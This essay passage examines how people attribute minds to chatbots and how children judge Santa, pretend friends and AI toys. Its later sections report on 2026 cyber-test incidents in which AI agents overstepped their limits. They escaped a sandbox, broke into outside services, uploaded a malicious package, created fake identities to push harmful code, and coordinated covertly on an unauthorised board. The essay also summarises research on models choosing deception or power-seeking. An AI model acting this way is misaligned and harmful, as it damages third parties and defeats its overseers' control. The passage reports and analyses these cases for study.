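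*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Colombatto and Fleming as finding that people attribute "some degree" of experience to ChatGPT, which is different from attributing some possibility of experience. A person can be certain that a snail has a little experience, or think there is a small chance that a chatbot has a lot. A single rating can't distinguish the two. Colombatto and Fleming also found that more frequent users of ChatGPT attributed more experience to it. Using ChatGPT may encourage people to see a mind in it, but people who already see one may also use it more.

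The wording in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, raises another difficulty, because one question covers both physical and emotional pain. After judging invented cases, participants thought about the AI systems they actually use, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and were asked "To what extent can generative AI systems experience physical or emotional pain?" They answered on a slider from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("A great deal"), so someone who rules out a headache but not distress had to give one number for both. The researchers then averaged this answer with the answer to a similar question about pleasure to get a score for experience. Averages across people can also mislead, since a mean of 10 could come from everybody answering 10, or from one person in ten answering 100 and the rest answering 0.

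In an experiment reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI. They randomly assigned each person to watch either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions. Participants then rated how far the models had each of 40 capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

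Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups, and a second study of 604 people nine months later found the same. Some participants may have repeated what they had just heard, since the video described language models as having intentions. But advertisements and news reports also tell people what a chatbot is, so the result is consistent with the virtual forest experiment, where people's expectations mattered more than the mist did.

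The machine video explained how the models produce text, but it did not lower the ratings. This counts against the idea that people see minds where they lack a mechanical explanation, although a few minutes of explanation may have been too little. The video did make people less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. Knowing how a chatbot works may make people more careful with it even if it doesn't change their view of its mind.

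### Attachment without a belief system

*‘Turing Animism’ and the Disenchantment of Social Cognition* (2026), a paper in the journal *Religions*, connects people's attachment to chatbots with animism, the treatment of animals, places or weather as persons. Animist traditions have rules about how to approach such persons, what one owes them and when to leave them alone. The paper argues that modern Western users still have animist intuitions but have lost the rules, so nothing restrains their attachment to a chatbot that is always patient and friendly, partly because developers trained it on people's approval.

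On this account, knowing that a chatbot is software does little to stop people from sensing a presence, because that sense comes before reflection. The paper's best evidence is a study of Replika, a companion app. One user said of their Replika that "she's not real", but also that the two of them "really" loved each other. Others kept using the app partly because they imagined their Replika sitting by the phone waiting for them. These users seem to have been attached without believing that anyone was there, much as people cry over characters in films.

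Other evidence cited in the paper suggests that explicit knowledge matters more than the paper allows. In a 2026 study by Tobias Kleinert and others, AI was better than humans at creating closeness in emotional conversations, but only when participants thought it was human. If belief could not affect the sense of a presence, thinking the AI was human should have made little difference.

The paper also relies on Guthrie's cost argument and Barrett's device, so it has the same problems. It cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of users show signs of problematic attachment. If nearly everyone has the intuitions and few have the rules, we need to know why the other 99.85% don't show such signs. Many may have milder attachments that the estimate misses, but by its own account the paper can't explain why users respond so differently.

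Some users also bring belief systems with them. Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who declared LaMDA sentient, was an ordained Christian mystic priest who said that his spiritual beliefs had shaped his conclusion. The users who posted about spirals joined communities with a shared vocabulary, much of it from older religions. Researchers could test whether animist rules protect people by comparing users who grew up in a living animist tradition with otherwise similar users who did not. The paper has no such comparison and assumes Western users throughout. It makes a good case that attachment doesn't require belief, but it doesn't show that losing animist rules makes attachment harmful.

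### When something does produce the reply

If naturalism is true, someone who hears a god in the thunder has inferred an agent where there is none. Psychology alone can't settle whether they are mistaken, and people who are quick to suspect an agent are sometimes right, as when a hiker suspects a bear is nearby and one is. A believer might even say that God gave people this tendency so that they could recognise him.

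A chatbot's reply does come from something, a model on a server, but a user may be wrong about what kind of thing that is. She may think a person is typing, or that the software is hurt when she closes the window. She can also make the opposite mistake of deciding that it is only text, and so leave an AI agent connected to her bank account.

Gray and colleagues' distinction between agency and experience helps separate these errors. A refund shows that the system can carry out a task, which is some evidence of agency in their sense, but it isn't evidence that anything feels pain. A person who takes the refund as a sign that the system is someone is inferring experience from evidence of agency.

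The consequences of a mistake are different too. The hiker lost almost nothing by her detour, but a lonely user who takes a persona for a friend may give it years of evenings and subscription fees. The hiker also bears the consequences of either mistake herself. A user who sees a mind that isn't there does too, but if a chatbot could suffer, it would be the one harmed when she failed to see its mind. She therefore can't use Guthrie's reasoning to work out whether it is safer to assume a mind or to assume none until she has decided how much each mistake matters.

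### Checks that reduce the bias

A judge can begin by replacing "Does it have a mind?" with narrower questions. Can it remember yesterday's conversation? Can it send a payment without approval? Does it feel anything? She can test the first two, but she can't answer the third from the results.

She should also avoid supplying the answer. Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know that it was sentient, then asked if this was true. For a fairer test, she could start several new conversations, some with that assumption and some with the opposite one. If the model agrees with both, she can't learn anything about sentience from its agreement.

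A researcher can measure the effect of expectation by adapting the online sermon study by Jackson and colleagues. Two groups would read the same chatbot transcripts and rate how much the writer can feel. One group would be told that a human wrote the replies, and the other that software did. A third group, also told that software wrote them, could rate the replies with the name, the word "I" and the expressions of emotion removed. Comparing the second and third groups' ratings would show how much those cues matter.

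Reinecke and colleagues suggest first warning people about their tendency to see human traits in chatbots, then showing them a convincing answer that contains an error. The idea comes from misinformation research, and they have not tested it with chatbots. Chen's machine video gives some reason to hope this approach would make people check answers more carefully, but less reason to think it would change their beliefs about the chatbot's mind.

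These checks could also make a judge too skeptical. The people who expected few voices in the noise missed some that were there, and someone certain that software can never feel would dismiss any evidence that it did. Before reading the transcripts, the judge should write down which results would make her think a mind more likely and which less likely.

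## How children sort Santa Claus, pretend friends and voice assistants

An adult can split the question of whether a chatbot has a mind into narrower ones and test some of them. A five-year-old may write to Santa, play with a pretend friend and talk to an AI toy in the same week, and must decide what each one is without a theory of minds or machines. She can go by what adults say, what rituals her family performs, whether she has met the figure and whether it answers her. Psychologists have studied all four cues, though rarely one at a time.

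### How real thirteen figures seem

In *The child's pantheon* (2020), Kapitány, Nelson and colleagues asked 176 Australian children aged two to eleven how real they thought various figures were. Parents questioned 95 of them for an online survey, and a research assistant questioned the other 81 at a science museum. The children answered by choosing up to nine stars in the online survey and up to ten at the museum. Fifty-six adults, mostly students, also rated the figures.

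The researchers expected the thirteen figures to form five groups:

- real people: someone the child knew, and The Wiggles, a children's band who appear on television as themselves
- cultural figures: Santa, the Easter Bunny and the Tooth Fairy
- ambiguous figures: dinosaurs and aliens
- mythical figures: unicorns, ghosts and dragons
- fictional figures: SpongeBob, Princess Elsa and Peter Pan

They then used a statistical procedure that groups two figures if children who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly too. Santa, the Easter Bunny and the Tooth Fairy formed a group in both samples, and children rated them almost as real as real people. The other groups held up less well. Aliens joined dragons and ghosts instead of dinosaurs, and unicorns joined the fictional characters in one sample and the dragons in the other.

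Older children rated fictional characters much lower than younger children did, and real people higher. Ratings of Santa's group hardly changed with age in the first sample but fell clearly in the second. Parents had asked the questions in the first sample, and the researchers suggest that some children may have hidden their disbelief from them. Belief may also drop sharply at around seven or eight, which a straight line fitted across all ages would miss. On a scale from 0 to 8, adults rated most invented figures near zero but gave ghosts an average of 2.26.

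Here too, a moderate average may hide extreme answers. In practice questions, children in the first sample gave even singing chairs an average of 3.3 stars out of nine, perhaps because a minority of them chose nine.

### Whether ritual makes Santa believable

Kapitány and colleagues argue that the effort adults put into rituals helps persuade children that a figure is real. Santa, the Easter Bunny and the Tooth Fairy are also the figures for whom children have to do something, such as leave out cookies, hunt for eggs or put a tooth under the pillow. Scientific American reported the study as concluding that rituals are responsible for children's acceptance of Santa, but the researchers called this a hypothesis, conceded that they had not run an experiment, and had no data on the families' rituals.

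The design can't support a causal claim. All three figures have rituals, bring gifts and are vouched for by adults, so the ratings could look the same if only the gifts or parents' assurances persuaded children. Rituals also come with explanations. As Kapitány wrote elsewhere, adults keep telling children that the tree and the cookies are for Santa. Another possible explanation for the grouping is that children stop believing in all three figures together. A girl who finds out that her parents fill her stocking can easily guess that they also take her teeth, so her ratings of all three would fall, whatever had made her believe in them.

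An earlier study by the psychologist Jacqueline Woolley and others, which Kapitány and colleagues summarise, comes closer to a test. In the week before Halloween, two adults visited a school on separate days and described the Candy Witch, a friendly witch who swaps toys for candy. To get a visit, a child had to save some candy and a parent had to phone the witch. Most children said she was real, and older children who took part in the ritual believed in her more strongly than those who had only heard about her. About half the children who were told that Princess Alice was in the room said they believed in her.

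But a child who leaves out candy and finds a toy in its place has both performed a ritual and received a gift. To separate the two, researchers would need some children to leave out candy and find it untouched, and others to receive a toy without leaving anything.

### Meeting Santa

Most children who meet Santa in a shopping mall don't think he is the real one. George Mason University's *What kids understand about Santa Claus* (2017) reports that among children aged three to ten, 40% thought the mall Santa was the real Santa, 40% thought he wasn't but had some magical qualities, 15% thought he was in touch with the real Santa, and 5% thought he was just a man in a costume. More than half therefore didn't think he was the real Santa but still saw him as a link to something magical.

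In one study, the more Santas children had seen, the more likely they were to believe that the one in front of them was real. The psychologist Thalia Goldstein, who worked on the study, suggests that children take the many Santas as evidence that he can be everywhere. Alternatively, parents who take a child to see several Santas may do more at home to encourage belief.

Children don't seem to need to meet a figure in person to believe it is real. About 41% of the Australian children who answered questions about Santa said they had seen him in real life, but children rated the Tooth Fairy, whom few actors play, about as real as Santa.

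Children can also stop believing something despite adults' assurances. *Encounter with reality*, a 1994 study, interviewed 52 children who had stopped believing in Santa. Their parents had strongly encouraged the belief, but the children had generally discovered the truth by themselves at seven. They reported mostly positive feelings, while their parents mainly felt sad.

### Pretend friends

Parents promote Santa, but children invent pretend friends themselves. *A Developmental Investigation of Children's Imaginary Companions* (Taylor, Cartwright and Carlson, 1993) compared twelve four-year-olds who had pretend friends with fifteen who did not. The researchers first explained to each child that pretend friends are make-believe, then asked if the child had one. Eleven of the twelve said yes. The youngest said no, but when asked about Bla-Bla, whom a parent had mentioned, replied that Bla-Bla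 was a friend.

Parents rated 26 of the 27 children as believing that Santa was very real. The same children could evidently regard a figure they had made up as pretend while believing in a made-up figure they had learned about from adults.

About seven months later, the researchers tested whether children with pretend friends were worse at telling fantasy from reality. Twelve children with such friends and fourteen without saw drawings of a boy with a real cookie and a boy pretending to have one. They were asked, for example, which boy could eat his cookie. Those with pretend friends answered an average of 3.42 of the five questions correctly, and the others 2.93. Both groups also saw pictures of impossible events, such as a pig playing the banjo, and said about one in five could happen in real life.

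Neither difference was statistically significant, but the groups were too small for that to mean much. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published cookie scores runs from half a question worse for the children with pretend friends to one and a half questions better, so they are unlikely to have been much worse at this task.

Their behaviour at home could suggest otherwise. One child insisted that the family leave the television on so that a pretend friend wouldn't be lonely, and a parent pretended to fasten a seatbelt around another pretend friend. Taylor and Mottweiler (2022) argue in *Imaginary Companions* that children aren't really confused when they say they can't control their companions, though they can seem to be.

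An interviewer could easily mistake a child's pretending for belief. In the 1993 study, thirteen of the children without pretend friends agreed to pretend that a real friend was in the laboratory. Ten of them then said that they or the experimenter could see or touch the absent friend. The experimenter had joined in the pretending, so the children probably answered as part of the game. A child who tells a researcher that a toy loves her may also be pretending.

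### From smart speakers to AI toys

Many children have a smart speaker at home, such as Amazon's Alexa, that answers when they speak. Ying Xu and Mark Warschauer found in 2020 that three- to six-year-olds sometimes described these devices as having properties of both living things and artifacts, or as being neither. In 2023, Teresa Flanagan and colleagues asked children aged four to eleven about Alexa, a robot vacuum cleaner and a humanoid robot. The children's answers fell into three clusters: whether a machine has experiences, whether it has a mind, and whether people should treat it well. Older children attributed fewer of these features to the machines.

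*Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* found no difference between adults and children in how much Alexa seemed like a real person to them. However, the estimate was so imprecise that one group's odds of giving a more humanlike rating could have been more than four times the other's.

These speakers had a fairly limited range of responses, but newer toys use language models, so they can answer remarks that nobody planned for. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) describes a study from October 2025 in which eight children aged six to eleven played with three such toys made by the company Curio. The children asked the toys about their names, birthdays and favourite colours, as they might ask a new classmate. One girl wanted a toy to have a phone number so that it could talk to them at other times. A boy tickled a toy's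 toes and was disappointed that it didn't laugh. The adults sometimes suggested that the children introduce themselves or ask a question, so not all of this curiosity was spontaneous.

The toys often failed to follow the conversation. One girl asked for a story, then told the toy to continue, and it either went silent or asked what she would like to do today. She shook it, asked if it was awake and finally decided that it didn't work.

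Younger children had similar trouble with Gabbo, one of the same toys. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes how researchers filmed 14 children playing with it at London children's centres. Some hugged and kissed it or said they loved it, though the researcher Emily Goodacre noted that this might simply reflect vivid imaginations. When a five-year-old said "I love you", Gabbo answered with a reminder to follow "the guidelines provided". When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open it and changed the subject. A silent teddy bear would have been better for this game, because the child would have opened the present for it.

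### What an answer shows

Santa, a pretend friend and an AI toy each rely on different people, or on software, for the cues a child uses.

| Cue | Santa | A pretend friend | An AI toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What adults say | That he is real | That it is pretend, if they know about it | That it is a toy, though adverts may call it a friend |
| Ritual | Cookies, letters, a tree | Whatever the child invents, such as a place at the table | None that most families share |
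| Contact | Actors, and gifts from parents | Only in pretence | The child can hold it |
| Replies | An adult writes or speaks them | The child makes them up | Software produces them |

If a girl alone in her room asks Santa for a story about a snail who is afraid of the sea, nothing happens. If she puts the request in a letter, her mother can read it and leave a story under the tree. Her pretend friend can tell the story only if she makes it up. Unlike Santa, an AI toy that is working can tell it straight away without an adult's help, although adults built the toy and wrote its instructions.

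A reply is good evidence that something has processed a child's words only if a different remark would have brought a different reply. An old-fashioned doll that picks at random from ten recorded sentences will still play the one that suits "I'm sad" one time in ten. "What would you like to do today?" suits almost any remark, so it is very weak evidence that the doll has processed what the child said.

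*Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviews 35 studies and argues that conversation alone is enough to make children treat a chatbot like a person. In ten of the studies, children did so with characters that looked nothing like people, including a tree, an emu and a lagoon. This is good evidence that a human face isn't necessary. But some of these characters also had expressive voices or personalities, so the studies can't show that conversation alone was enough.

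An experiment could separate the effect of fitting replies from the effect of what adults say. Half the children would talk to a toy that answered them, and half to an identical toy that replayed answers given to another child. Within each half, an adult would tell some children that a computer was talking and others that a person was. If fitting replies matter more, the children's views should differ more between the two toys than between the two explanations.

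### Real, alive and able to feel

Even then, researchers would learn little by asking whether the toy is "real", because the word is ambiguous. A toy bear is a real toy but not a real bear, and the man in the mall is a real man but may not be the real Santa. Kapitány and colleagues took "real" to mean that a figure exists, or once existed, with a body and a will of its own. Some of the children evidently meant something else, since they said dinosaurs were no longer real.

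A child may think a figure is real without thinking it is alive or has feelings, or give it feelings while knowing it isn't real. She may think Santa is real, alive and pleased with his cookies. Her pretend friend isn't real but gets lonely within the game. Her AI toy is there and answers her, but she may think it isn't alive and be unsure whether it minds being dropped.

Children also separate thinking from feeling, much as adults did when they rated God and the robot Kismet. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, children thought an AI called SmartBot could think for itself and make decisions about as well as a woman called Ms. Shelby, but was much less able to experience things. Children in *The Minds That Matter* rated a robot with feelings as the nicest and a robot that could think as the smartest. They began to make such distinctions at about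 age seven or eight.

Some children say that a chatbot is "programmed by humans" and then ask what its favourite colour is. Jayathilake and Ma found this double view in eight of their 35 studies and interpret it as a willing suspension of disbelief. A child might also ask because she wants to know whether a programmed thing can have a favourite colour. When a chatbot stops answering, children sometimes say it is tired, scared or dead. They may mean this literally, or they may be speaking figuratively, as adults do when they say a battery is dead.

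Asking about each ability separately is more useful. *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025) examined whether children thought a chatbot could see, hear, know, feel or decide. The children had first made up stories with the chatbot, with a parent and with both. A child who says that the chatbot hears her but doesn't feel anything is being consistent, and she may be nearly right about the hearing.

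Knowing that a toy isn't alive wouldn't protect her from everything that worries the Cambridge researchers. When a three-year-old told the toy Gabbo "I'm sad", it misheard and replied that it was "a happy little bot". Goodacre worries that children may tell a toy about their feelings instead of telling an adult, and then get no comfort from either.

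## Which effects of AI personas need believers and which do not

The toy Gabbo can comfort or upset a three-year-old only if she listens to it. A refund from Ava, the invented shop persona, changes a bank balance even if nobody reads what Ava writes. Whether a persona needs believers therefore depends on how its output takes effect. This can happen in at least five ways, which don't all require the same belief.

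| Route | Whose belief matters, and in what | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|
| Words to someone who takes the persona for a person | The reader's, that a person wrote them | Most of the persuasion, and somewhat less comfort |
| Words to someone who knows it is a machine | The reader's, that what they say is true or useful | Amusement, and perhaps some comfort |
| Tool calls | Nobody's, unless a person has to approve the result | The payment, the deleted file or the break-in |
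| Messages to other AI agents | Nobody's, as long as only agents act on them | Whatever the receiving agents do |
| Human writing about AI that enters training data | The writers', if belief or fear made them write | The effect of fiction, jokes and machine-written text about AI |

### One argument under three labels

The online sermon study kept the text the same and changed only its stated author. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) did the same with policy arguments and 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each participant read an argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all four arguments, and the researchers corrected its factual errors. They randomly assigned participants to be told that the author was an expert AI model, that it was a human policy expert, or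 nothing about the author.

Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading. Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The rise was about one point smaller under the AI label than under the human label, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 points larger. The AI label may not have reduced the effect at all, and it probably reduced it by less than a third. Support rose almost exactly as much under the AI label as it did with no label.

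Most people believed the label they saw (94.6% for the AI label and 89.3% for the human one). When the researchers left out those who didn't, the gap grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. But this removed about 5% of the AI-label group and 11% of the human-label group, and people who suspected that the "policy expert" was a machine may have been more sceptical readers in general. If so, leaving them out would make the human label look more effective than it was. Older participants were an exception to the main result, since they responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

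The researchers chose policies on which few people have firm views, and both labels presented the writer as an expert, so the result may not hold for an issue like abortion or for a label that just says "chatbot". Everyone read an argument, so part of the 9.74 points may come from answering the same question twice. That would affect all three groups alike and would not bias the comparison between labels.

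Other experiments have found a larger penalty for AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes one in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. But people can call an argument unpersuasive and still move towards its conclusion. In another experiment from the review, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought the source less competent, but they rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it.

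A reader who changes her mind about student athletes has come to believe a claim in the message, so the effect still needs a believer in that sense. Telling her that a person wrote the message does little to make her believe the claim.

### Why sympathy loses more than argument

Who people think wrote a text matters more when the text offers sympathy. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI replied to people's accounts of emotional situations. People rated the replies as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when the label said that a human had written them.

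In one of the studies, described in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025), participants wrote about a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds for a reply. The researchers told them that either an AI or another participant was writing it, but an AI always wrote it. Participants who were told the reply came from a human gave ratings 0.34 standard deviations higher on average than those who were told it came from an AI. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the human-label group would give a higher rating than a random person from the AI-label group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

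Zhao, a doctoral student, repeated the study with a different model and 272 people and found a gap of 0.47. The write-up gives two different sets of averages, which put the gap at 0.7 or 0.9 points on a ten-point scale. In both sets, the replies labelled as AI still averaged above 8. Neither version of the study had a group that received an irrelevant reply or no reply, so these averages can't show whether most of the comfort survives without the belief. They would be the same if people gave 8 out of 10 to any polite message.

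Readers can weigh the reasons in an argument for paying student athletes whoever wrote it, but "I'm so sorry you went through that" is mostly a claim about the writer, and it is false if nobody is sorry. This would explain why Rubin and colleagues found that the label made the most difference to replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. Zhao also found a clear gap on those aspects, and a smaller, statistically non-significant gap on whether the reply showed understanding.

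On this explanation, the reader needs to believe that someone spent time on her. Participants who suspected that an AI had helped with a "human" reply found it less empathic, although Zhao's smaller study did not clearly find this. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some were willing to wait days or weeks for a human's reply rather than get a chatbot's at once. A helpline that admits its persona is software should then expect to give somewhat less comfort, but its advice should keep most of its influence. Months of conversation might increase or reduce these losses.

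### An unconvinced maintainer

Personas can also invent people. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, ran a security exercise in which agents had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. AISI left the agents connected to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise, across 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's Claude models, took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

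Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. All of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into an open-source project, where anyone can propose changes but a maintainer decides which to accept. The agent created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve its code, but the maintainer refused.

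Only part of this attempt depended on belief. The agent opened the accounts and submitted the code regardless of what anyone believed. But the code would enter the project only if the maintainer believed it was safe, and the invented people were meant to create that belief. A careless maintainer might have approved the code without noticing the invented people. AISI notes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success.

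### Intrusions nobody had to believe in

An AI model can break into a computer without such approval. Earlier in July, OpenAI models escaped a supposedly isolated environment during a test by using an unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Thubron reports in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that the campaign lasted more than four days and compromised accounts on four other services. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes other cases that month in which agents tried to compromise outside systems and sometimes succeeded.

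The owners presumably believed that these systems were secure, and might have protected them better otherwise, but that is a belief about their own software. The intrusion didn't require them to believe anything about the agents. Any such belief would have hindered it, because people who suspect an intruder look for one. AISI's staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July and had stopped every run within an hour. An intruding agent does best when nobody knows about it, unlike a saint, whose influence depends on people having heard of him.

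Some cases combine both kinds of effect. In another incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which people install most Python software. The Anadolu Agency reported in July that the package ran on 15 systems. Anyone who installed the package by hand had to trust it, but nobody had to know that an AI had made it.

### What the model itself "believed"

These definitions count only people's beliefs, but investigators also wanted to know what the model thought its targets were. Anthropic says that in the PyPI case, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. If this mistake caused the attack, correcting it should have prevented the attack.

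*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this in simulated reruns of AISI's test. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave the model a summary of its work so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often with this edit as without it.

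The researchers changed the evidence, but this may not have changed the model's view of its target, so that view may still have made a difference. Mythos 5 often went on to conclude that the person was simulated. This was true in these reruns, but the model's reasons for concluding it were bad.

In another part of the experiment, the researchers took the same point in the task and sometimes let the model continue and sometimes asked it whether continuing would harm anyone. The model often attacked in situations where, when asked, it said that real people would be harmed. So inferring what a model "believes" from what it writes may not help its operators predict what it will do. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models.

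### Agents that write to other agents

During the AISI exercise, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with any other agent working on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found these and used them. No person had to believe the messages, or even read them. The later agents could hardly have used those accounts without some trace of the earlier agent, so this is good evidence that its output changed what they did.

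The Hugging Face attack involved far more agents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The messages did not necessarily recruit all 700, because agents that run on similar models and have the same task may think of the same plan separately. To measure the board's influence, researchers would need to run identical agents without access to it. If 500 of every 1,200 still attacked, the board would account for about 200 of the 700. The board might also make an attack more effective, which a count of attackers would not measure.

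The apparent culture of AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for them that opened in January 2026, may have come partly from people. Within days of the opening, accounts were posting the scriptures of a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. People set up the agents and could tell them what to post, and a person could also pretend to be an agent. A verse might therefore be an agent's response to other agents' posts, an owner's idea that an agent wrote up, or a joke that someone typed.

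We can't tell which from the verses alone. An investigator would need the owners' instructions and a log of what each agent did. If the logs showed that owners had asked for 60 of 100 verses and typed another 15 themselves, the agents would have produced 25 without being asked, though perhaps only after reading the other 75. Without logs, timing is a weaker clue. An agent that visits the site every four hours posts at regular intervals, so a burst of verses between visits suggests that its owner stepped in.

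Even the 25 verses would show only that agents can pass religious language to one another. The religion would have effects outside the site if an agent spent money because of a verse, or if an owner took a verse seriously. The agent's spending would not require anyone to believe the verse.

### Stories about AI in the training data

Texts about AI can also change how later models behave, because developers train models on them. If many of these texts describe AI systems that lie and seize power, a model that has learned to predict them might make an AI character do the same.

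*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four small models that differed mainly in the text about AI they were trained on. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text without most of the writing about AI. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus millions of extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI behaved badly in one model's extra documents, for instance by deceiving its developers, and well in the other's.

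The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one, the assistant was designing its own successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The extra documents dealt with situations like 2,671 of these, but the researchers wrote none for the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, such as deceiving its developers or gaining power.

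| What the model learned from | Questions the extra documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most writing about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, even on questions they didn't cover. The bad examples raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the questions they covered and had no effect on the others. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so neither rate is strong evidence of a bad character. The rate fell from 45% to 31% when the researchers removed most of the ordinary writing about AI, which is better evidence that such writing does harm.

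All four models then went through the same post-training. Afterwards, the model trained on text about AI behaving badly chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary web text. The researchers suggest that early exposure may have made such behaviour easier to train away. When they added the bad examples only late in pre-training, some of the increase in misaligned behaviour persisted. The good examples kept most of their effect either way.

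These models are far smaller than the ones companies sell, and the researchers could afford only one training run for each. The models also chose between two written options rather than taking actions such as sending a payment or breaking into a server. Tice and colleagues say their questions measure a model's tendencies, not its ability to act on them.

Other language models wrote the extra documents, and a training program used them to adjust the numbers inside the new model, so nobody had to believe them. People wrote much of the ordinary web text, some of them because they feared AI. If nobody had ever believed anything about AI, the web would contain fewer warnings about it, though probably still some films and novels about it. Belief therefore influences what gets into the training data, but the data then affects the model whether or not anyone believes it. By contrast, a parent can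 tell the Santa story without believing it, but it affects the child only if the child believes it.

### Whether every payment is a matter of belief

A refund is worthless unless people accept it as money, whether Ava or a human clerk called Tom sends it. If a critic counted Ava's payment as belief-mediated for that reason, they would have to count Tom's as belief-mediated too, and nobody's payments would ever be direct.

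Over a year, Ava's effects do depend on a belief about her, as the critic could point out. An engineer restarts her server, and a manager pays for it because she believes Ava saves the shop money. If the manager stopped believing that, Ava would still send this afternoon's refunds but perhaps not next month's. But the manager also keeps Tom on because she believes he does his job well, so this dependence on belief doesn't separate an AI agent from a clerk.

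Ava does depend on her operators more completely than Tom depends on his employer. Tom can work somewhere else if the shop dismisses him, but the agents did nothing more once AISI's staff stopped the runs. Staff decisions also helped to cause the incident, as the letting agency helped to cause Nora's email about the late fee. AISI had left the internet open, and in some runs a faulty instruction implied that the exercise had no solution within its rules, although agents sometimes went beyond the rules in runs without this fault.

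Some of the agents' effects need even less acceptance than a payment does. Nobody can undo a break-in by declining to recognise it, as a bank can with a refund. In July the agents compromised people's accounts without those people agreeing to anything.

### Whether the model acts and the persona does nothing

A sceptic could still say that the model sent the refund and Ava's character had no effect. Researchers can test this by keeping the task the same and changing the persona.

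Tice and colleagues asked their finished models the same questions with and without an opening instruction that the assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. The models chose the misaligned action less often with the instruction, and this effect did not require any reader to believe in the honest assistant.

But many of the questions offer a choice between deceiving someone and being honest, so an instruction to be honest describes a character and also indicates which answer to pick, as a bare rule would. The model's training also mattered a lot. With the same instruction, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one whose training included text about AI behaving well.

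The experiment that turned a judge into a gavel by altering the internal activity of Google's Gemma model avoids the first problem because it added no rule. But it changed how the model talked, and the sceptic is asking what a model does. A better experiment would give an agent real tools in a test shop and compare three sets of instructions: the refund rules alone, the same rules with a generous character, and the same rules with a stern character. If refunds differed between the generous and stern versions, the character would have caused the difference.

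The sceptic might answer that the model, not the persona, would still have caused the effect. Keeling and Street compare a persona to a glider in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern that seems to crawl across the grid. The rules apply only to cells, but following the glider is a much better way to predict what it will hit in fifty steps than calculating every cell.

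The sceptic is right that the cells do everything the glider does. Nobody can move a glider without changing any cells. Likewise, nobody can change Ava's character without changing either the text the model receives or the numbers inside it. So no experiment could test the persona against the model as rival causes. An experiment can only show what happens when the description changes and the model stays the same, or when the model changes and the description stays the same.

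Keeling and Street's dispute with the philosopher Jonathan Birch suggests how to do the second. Birch imagines a patient who sees a different doctor at every visit. Reading a full transcript of the earlier appointments doesn't turn the new doctor into the old one, and he thinks the same is true of a chatbot when different data centres handle different parts of a conversation. Keeling and Street reply that two running copies of one model behave identically, like a second doctor with all the first one's memories and habits. They admit that this reply doesn't cover cases where a company hands part of a conversation to a different model. An investigator can make that switch deliberately by giving Ava's instructions and unfinished conversation to another model and checking whether the next decision changes.

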